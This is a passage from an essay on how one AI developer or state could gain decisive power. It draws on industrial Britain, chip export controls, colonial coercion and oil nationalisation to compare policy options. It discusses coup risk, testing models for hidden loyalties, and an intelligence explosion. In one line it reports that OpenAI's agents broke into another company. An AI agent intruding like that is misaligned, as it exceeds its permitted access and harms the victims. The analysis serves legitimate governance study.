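Foreign governments wanted British technology for military as well as commercial reasons. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* says they were anxious to make cannon as good as Britain's. France recruited John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester in 1719 who had supported the Jacobite rebellion, and he spent decades introducing English textile methods there. French manufacturers or their agents later visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages to anyone who would leave.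 Contracts, debts and a passport system made it hard for the recruits to go home, though some employers sent workers back to England to get the latest machines and recruit more people.

In Belgium, the crucial emigrant was William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* names him among the many ambitious workers who left Britain illegally. He began building textile machinery in Belgium around 1799, and his son John's works near Liège became one of the largest industrial enterprises in Europe. Local entrepreneurs also mattered, and Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization* gives the example of Fritz Harkort, a pioneer of the German machinery industry, who set out to build steam engines in the Ruhr and hired English mechanics.

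American states offered rewards. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague for building textile machinery. Samuel Slater, a young cotton-mill worker in Derbyshire, read about the award in a newspaper and decided to emigrate. He settled in Rhode Island, where in 1790 he started the first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill in the US. Two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell visited British mills and came home with the design of the power loom.

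A machine was often useless without someone who understood it. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced spinning machines, to Philadelphia. Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, could not assemble it. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, reports that buying machines or learning their designs was often not enough, so foreigners tried to hire experienced engineers.

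When Parliament questioned British experts in 1824 and 1825, they disagreed about whether the French could copy the machines from drawings alone. The London engineer Henry Maudslay and his colleagues thought encyclopaedia drawings would be enough, while manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said the French would need a full-size example. Jeremy suggests that both could be right at different stages. A country first needed people who knew the machines, but once it had its own industry, its mechanics could learn about later improvements from drawings or models.

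AI could make this first stage much shorter or much longer. An AI model that can do research contains both the technology and the expertise to improve it, so a thief who copied its weights would get both. But if the developer kept the weights safe and had replaced its researchers with AI, a rival would have nobody like Slater to hire. The British case therefore supports Davidson's belief that technology is hard to contain, but only if knowledge can still leave the leading project.

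*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated Britain's bans, that the policy grew more contradictory and finally became "incapable of enforcement". To reduce unemployment, Parliament had already allowed exports of the wire brushes used to prepare wool. It lifted the ban on skilled workers' emigration in 1824 and the remaining controls on machinery exports in 1843.

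Nobody can say how much the bans delayed industrialisation in other countries, because war and a shortage of skilled mechanics also held back the Continent. But Britain's lead did not depend on the bans, since its share of world output kept growing for a generation after 1843, according to Maddison's figures.

### The modern ban on chips

The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than mechanics were, because only a few factories make the best ones and a data centre is physical equipment, whereas mechanics could take what they knew abroad.

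The controls do seem to have limited how many chips Chinese companies have. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Microsoft alone finished the year with computing power equal to almost 3.5 million Nvidia H100s.

Smuggling has made up some of the difference. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

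The US government has also changed its policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 too, in return for 25%. The government was weighing its technological lead against money at home, as Parliament did when it exempted the wool brushes.

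Export controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. In May 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the leading models, although the controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese developers since then. The controls have also given Chinese chip designers guaranteed customers, which might bring their replacements for Nvidia's chips to market sooner.

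This evidence suggests that the controls have reduced China's computing power much more than the quality of its models. The chip shortage has little visible effect on today's products, but it would matter much more in a software explosion because it would limit how many AI researchers a Chinese company could run.

### How Britain lost its lead

Britain fell behind gradually, and when it did so depends on the measure. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was 50% more productive per worker than British industry in 1870 and about twice as productive by the First World War. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain still produced more manufactured goods than any other country in 1880, with about 23% of the world total. By 1913 its share had fallen to 14%, behind the US with 32% and Germany with 15%.

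Britain led for roughly a century after its first cotton mills opened in the 1770s. If AI made industrial change 100 times as fast, a comparable lead would last about a year.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers an explanation for both Britain's rise and its decline. He thinks it matters more how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies than whether it dominates a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals. The usual account emphasizes the large profits that a dominant country makes before others catch up. General-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or electricity, can improve almost every industry, but they take decades to do so, and a country needs many ordinary engineers to put them to use.

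Ding tests this on three cases. France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools during the first industrial revolution, but Britain had more mechanics who could fit machines into all kinds of workshops. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, while the US spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its whole manufacturing sector. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the US. He argues that it did not partly because computing spread faster through the American economy.

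If AI follows this pattern, a four-month lead will matter little, and the winner will be the country whose hospitals, factories and offices use AI best. Export controls meant to preserve a frontier lead would then affect the balance of power less than training engineers would. Three cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since population size could explain some of the same results. The US had more people than Britain by 1913 and more than Japan in the 1980s. But Ding's explanation fits the timing of Britain's decline better than stolen inventions do, because the US overtook Britain long after copying the cotton mill.

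An AI system that does its own research could break this pattern in two ways. The countries Ding studied gained from a new technology as people learned to use it, and inventing it gave a country no special ability to invent the next version. In a software explosion, the leading project would use each model to build a better one before most of the economy had adopted the first. AI could also do much of the engineering needed to fit it into other businesses, so the leader would need fewer trained people to spread it.

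The second possibility is less convincing for physical work, because AI cannot remove the need to build new factories and power stations. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a software lead would quickly give a state half of the world's output. It is less reassuring about hacking or weapons design, which do not depend on the whole economy adopting AI.

### Rivals and weaker states

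After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain had the strongest navy and the most advanced industry in the world, but it did not rule France, Russia, Prussia or the United States. It fought Russia in the 1850s with France as an ally. It could not prevent Germany from uniting in 1871 and becoming a stronger industrial rival. These countries could copy British technology, and they had armies large enough to make an invasion hopeless or very expensive.

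China was in a much weaker position, even though its economy was larger. By Maddison's estimates, it produced about a third of world output in 1820, compared with Britain's 5%. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, most of it grown in India, where the East India Company controlled production. Britain sent a fleet, starting the First Opium War.

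The fleet included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could travel up shallow rivers and tow sailing warships into position. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, which let them cut off much of the grain supply to Beijing. The next month, China agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

Steam power was only part of the reason Britain won. Most of the British warships still used sails, and the Chinese government was short of money and had outdated artillery. But the war shows that a country can coerce another with a far larger economy if it has a big enough advantage where they fight. Davidson's threshold of half of world output is for outgrowing everyone else, and a leading country might be able to force concessions from weaker states long before it reached that threshold.

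Having new industry on their own soil might not be enough for those states to keep up. Davidson expected robots built in Germany to help Germany keep pace with the US. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that European colonisers had built factories, mines and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through peaceful trade, and had still ended up more powerful. He added that the colonies later became independent, but he did not expect AI to allow a similar recovery.

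Foreign-built industry can also have the opposite result, as it did in Belgium. Cockerill's machines helped make Belgium one of the first industrial countries on the Continent, whereas British railways in India served an economy that Britain governed. The outcome depended on who could tax the new industry, train people to run it and decide what it would build next. Germany's government could do all of this, so Germany looks more like Belgium than like colonial India, unless the leading country can also coerce the German government.

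Most countries today have neither nuclear weapons nor a supplier as hard to replace as ASML, so they would be the easiest for a state that leads in AI to coerce.

Some countries did recover from this kind of pressure. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, the Japanese government hired thousands of foreign experts, sent students abroad and built a modern navy. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, about 50 years later. A country attempting this during an intelligence explosion might have only a few months, and it would probably have to rent AI experts from the country that had coerced it.

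## How do the choice of actors and the choice of comparison change the advice?

Suppose a US company has a six-month lead in AI and keeps its best model for internal use. Its products look no better than its competitors', but the hidden model does most of the company's research. Officials in Washington know that the model exists but little else. What they should do depends partly on which historical comparison they use and whom they count as having a say.

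### One company, five comparisons

| Comparison | Main danger | Who could prevent it | Policy it suggests | Fact that would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | A company acquires the powers of a government one at a time | The legislature of its home country | Limit the company's powers early and put an expiry date on them | The company pulls ahead in months, before a legislature can correct its first mistake |
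| Iberian conquests | A small group wins with its partners' forces, then rules the partners | Those partners, such as armies, businesses and foreign governments | Avoid depending on one company's model and share warnings about what it can do | No epidemic, civil war or similar crisis has weakened the other side |
| Industrial Britain | One country outgrows the others | Governments of the countries behind it | Acquire the technology and train engineers to use it | The lead is in hacking or weapons, which don't depend on the wider economy |
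| Manhattan Project | A hostile state builds or steals the technology first | The national government | Take over the project and guard the model weights | Private companies already own the technology and sell it around the world |
| Intelsat | One country's monopoly leads others to resist it or build rivals | A coalition of governments | Share ownership and votes with allies, then renegotiate | One member gains a decisive strategic advantage before the renegotiation |

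Some of this advice conflicts. The Manhattan Project suggests putting the best models and researchers into one guarded programme, while the Iberian conquests suggest keeping several suppliers.

Britain's history can support opposite policies. A German minister might conclude that Germany should recruit American AI engineers, while an American official might conclude that the US should stop those engineers from leaving.

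The histories of the East India Company and Intelsat both suggest that Washington should settle terms while the AI company still needs something from it, such as permits or protection from spies. Parliament gained most of its powers over the East India Company when the Company needed a bailout or a new charter, and Intelsat's members committed in their first agreement to negotiate again.

No private organisation in the five cases hid its most important capability from its own government. News of the East India Company's wars reached London within months, and the government itself kept the Manhattan Project secret. The case for inspecting internal models therefore has to rest mainly on how AI companies work today.

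### Changing the list of actors

Even if officials agree on a comparison, they can get different advice by listing different actors. The Manhattan Project shows how.

If the US and Chinese governments are the only actors, the company's six-month lead is America's lead. The problem looks like a race, and the advice is about speed and secrecy. Experts disagree even about speed. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could make the world more stable, because governments are most likely to miscalculate during the long period of uncertainty before AGI. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that haste is making developers cut corners.

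Countries might also be competing in more than one race. The American research organisation RAND (2026) describes five related races, including races to build AGI, gain military power from AI and use AI throughout the economy. It adds that AI's value to a country depends on the benefits left after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A country could therefore build AGI first and still do worse than a rival that used weaker systems well.

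Including companies among the actors turns the problem into one of oversight. The Manhattan Project's contractors owned neither the plants nor the bombs, but the company in the scenario owns its model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees one race among about five companies and another between two superpowers. He compares the first with the narcotics trade and the second with the nuclear arms race around 1960. He expects an arms-control agreement between the US and China to help with both races, because it would reduce the pressure on American companies to behave like a mafia.

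Ferguson also gives less dramatic precedents for oversight. In the 1890s, Underwriters Laboratories tested products privately, and its standards became almost compulsory once building codes and insurers adopted them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a new industry safety body. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's view that such systems need independent experts, broad participation, serious consequences for staying out, and a regulator, insurer or court to back them up. The White House Accord falls short of this because the companies choose their own auditors and no court can enforce it.

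A law that supervises an AI company as a whole could still miss a chief executive who personally commands its AI systems. If officials treat individuals inside the company as separate actors, they also have to consider the risk of a coup. They might require several people to approve any change to the model's instructions, protect employees who report abuses, and test the model for hidden loyalties. If they nationalised the company, they would need similar rules for themselves, because secrecy like the Manhattan Project's would leave very few people able to object to how officials used the AI.

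Counting suppliers among the actors makes bargaining relevant. Much of the Manhattan Project's uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo, so the US and Britain had to negotiate with a Belgian mining company and the Belgian government. AI companies similarly depend on chipmakers and cloud providers. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan writes that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI's board in November 2023 but was the company's main funder and cloud provider. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. O'Sullivan thinks this decided the outcome.

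A chip supplier could use the same kind of influence for the public's benefit, for example by refusing to deliver chips to a company that kept inspectors out. If the company already had enough chips, its cloud provider would have to apply the pressure instead.

All these lists leave out the people who would live with the result. Nobody asked for the consent of the Congolese miners who dug the uranium or the New Mexico families who lived downwind of the first nuclear test. Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

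Amodei has tried to answer this kind of objection. He told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments. He said this would take years, which is much too slow for a six-month lead. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the more basic objection that nobody voted to build AGI. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but it didn't ask them whether the system should exist, and the company decided what to do with their answers.

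People have some influence over the buildings AI needs. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) notes that data centres need land, permits and electricity, and calls for a halt to new computing capacity for the largest models until enforceable standards are in place. According to a count Ferguson cites, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. But a halt to construction would not stop a company from improving its model on the chips it already has. Local permits also give no say to people in countries without data centres, who would need to get one through their governments or an international agreement.

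Including more actors is fairer but can slow decisions. If every ally, supplier and citizens' group had a veto, the company might finish a software explosion before they agreed on anything. The government could reduce this conflict by letting outsiders help write the rules in advance and giving a smaller body the power to apply them quickly.

### How to judge a comparison

Comparisons can influence policy even when nobody has examined them closely. American leaders in the 1960s compared Vietnam with Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and with Korea, where the US had fought a communist invasion. A Rockefeller Foundation piece points out that Vietnam differed from both and warns that phrases such as "an FDA for AI" can mislead in the same way.

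Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and shows how a label can determine which policies people consider. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and states compete for it. If it is like sunlight, people should share it widely. If it is like labour, the people who produced it have a claim to it. Similarly, calling AI a strategic asset leads officials to think about arms races, while calling it a tool for concentrating power leads them to think about surveillance.

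Comparisons have a limited effect on which policies people prefer. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "virus" group was more likely to favour policies resembling public health measures, but most of that group still preferred law and order.

Comparing AI to nuclear technology has also led people to different institutions. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Altman suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Leopold Aschenbrenner used nuclear history to predict a national project.

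Maas recommends asking which features a comparison emphasises, which it hides, and which institutions would gain authority if people accepted it. He thinks an analogy is more or less suitable for a purpose rather than right or wrong. That view works for a label such as "the new electricity", but people often use historical comparisons to argue that one thing will cause another, and such causal claims can be wrong.

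It helps to ask first whether the same cause operates on both sides of a comparison. In a 2023 paper that Ferguson discusses, the historian Matthew Lowenstein compares people in an age of superhuman AI with horses after the arrival of engines. The number of horses on American farms fell from about 20 million to 1.6 million in 1974. Horses depended on owners who bred them only while they were useful, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. But people get some of their political power from being useful as workers and soldiers, so Lowenstein's comparison is better evidence that they could lose influence than that they would die out.

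The test also shows a weakness in the nuclear comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that governments should not expect to control its spread as they have with nuclear weapons. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of other innovations that are not physically destructive.

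A good comparison should also include failures. Governments can spend heavily on a technology and still not get it, though the Manhattan Project alone might suggest otherwise. Maas mentions a US military programme that spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of "machines that think". Japan's government ran an AI programme, the Fifth Generation project, over much of the same period. Neither produced human-level AI. Kokotajlo's argument about Cortés also looks weaker when the expeditions that failed are counted.

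A comparison is more useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. Aschenbrenner's does, because he set a date for a US government project. Allison Stanger's warning about an "AI Raj" is harder to test, because she expects technology firms to take over more public functions and almost any new government contract would fit that prediction. She could improve the prediction by naming a function, a date and an event that would count against it.

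### Oil companies and nationalisation

People rarely compare control of AI with the history of the oil industry, although governments have repeatedly taken valuable technology and equipment from private oil companies. Using this comparison also means counting the countries that host data centres among the actors.

In 1901 the ruler of Persia gave a British investor the right to look for oil in most of the country for 60 years, in return for cash, shares and 16% of the profits. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares such concessions with the "sovereign" AI systems that companies now sell to governments. Oil companies promised modernity and growth, but a country that signed a concession gave up some control over its territory. A government that buys a "sovereign" AI system may likewise depend on the foreign company that supplies it. The paper recommends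 measuring how much technology the buyer receives and tracing what happens to its data.

Nationalisation gave governments control of the oil fields, but not always the staff or buyers they needed. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951. The British staff left, foreign companies refused to buy the oil, and exports almost stopped. Two years later the US and Britain helped overthrow the prime minister, and a group of foreign companies took over production. Saudi Arabia was more successful. It bought the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept the help of the company's American owners. By then, oil-producing countries were also coordinating their policies and had more trained staff of their own.

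This suggests that a sudden takeover of the company in the scenario could fail if officials got the model but lost the engineers and suppliers. A gradual purchase would be safer, but Saudi Arabia's took seven years, and the company's lead is only six months.

Oil is a poor guide to who gains bargaining power over time. An oil company was strongest before it invested. Once it had built wells and pipelines, it could not take them away, so the host government could demand a larger share. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain. It may apply to a data centre and its chips, but an AI company can copy its model's weights to another country and stop sending updates. If its models improve quickly, the company gains bargaining power after it invests, because the version it leaves behind soon becomes useless.

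Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that oil companies wanted access to a resource the host country had, while AI companies say they are bringing one. Oil also has to come from particular places, whereas companies present AI as something every country can develop.

Nationalisation did not always give ordinary people more say, either. Many political scientists think oil income helped some rulers stay in power because they relied less on taxes and could ignore the people who would have paid them. A government that owned the leading AI project might also need fewer workers and soldiers. Adding a host government to the list of actors therefore does not add its citizens.

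### Whom does talk of superintelligence serve?

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the whole discussion favours the companies that its participants say they worry about. When executives warn that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, he argues, they present themselves as the only people who can prevent it. They can then ask for enormous investment and resist outside control. The threat of China makes slowing down seem reckless, while harm that AI is already doing, such as constant monitoring of warehouse workers, gets less attention.

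Others share some of his suspicion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025) says the excitement makes him suspicious, especially since people define AGI in so many ways.

These are good reasons to distrust a company's own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads. But a warning that benefits a company can still be true. O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025 that theories of superintelligence had little connection with how AI systems were developing. That claim was harder to defend a year later, after AI had started doing a substantial share of AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

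Warnings can also backfire on the companies. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She wanted Congress to rein in the companies, whereas O'Sullivan describes deference.

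His remedies would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. They include public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, proof of safety before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous work. His best criticism is that a list of actors limited to Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory gives the public no say in whether any of them should build the technology.

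### Would one actor gain this much control?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that anyone would control an intelligence explosion. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI because an AI system's effects depend greatly on how people design the environment around it and are not determined by its abilities.

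Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best systems within months. They would therefore rather make society more resilient, with many separate defences, than rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. This approach would help whether the threat is a hostile state, a criminal or an ambitious company.

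They are also wary of what they call extraordinary government intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not happened, restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, an emergency order to seize the company in the scenario would need a very strong justification. A law requiring the company to let inspectors examine its internal models would need less because, although still a precaution, it would go through Congress and restrict the company whose conduct was the concern.

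Their argument about bottlenecks is weaker for an intelligence explosion than for misuse, because automating AI research takes a large stock of chips. Governments can use that physical bottleneck only if they know who has the chips.

*AI as Normal Technology* also has critics who think it relies too much on the past. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because businesses have to build products and reorganise their work, but they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for this. A company that uses its own model for hacking or AI research does not have to wait either, so a six-month lead in the scenario could matter even if other businesses adopt AI slowly.
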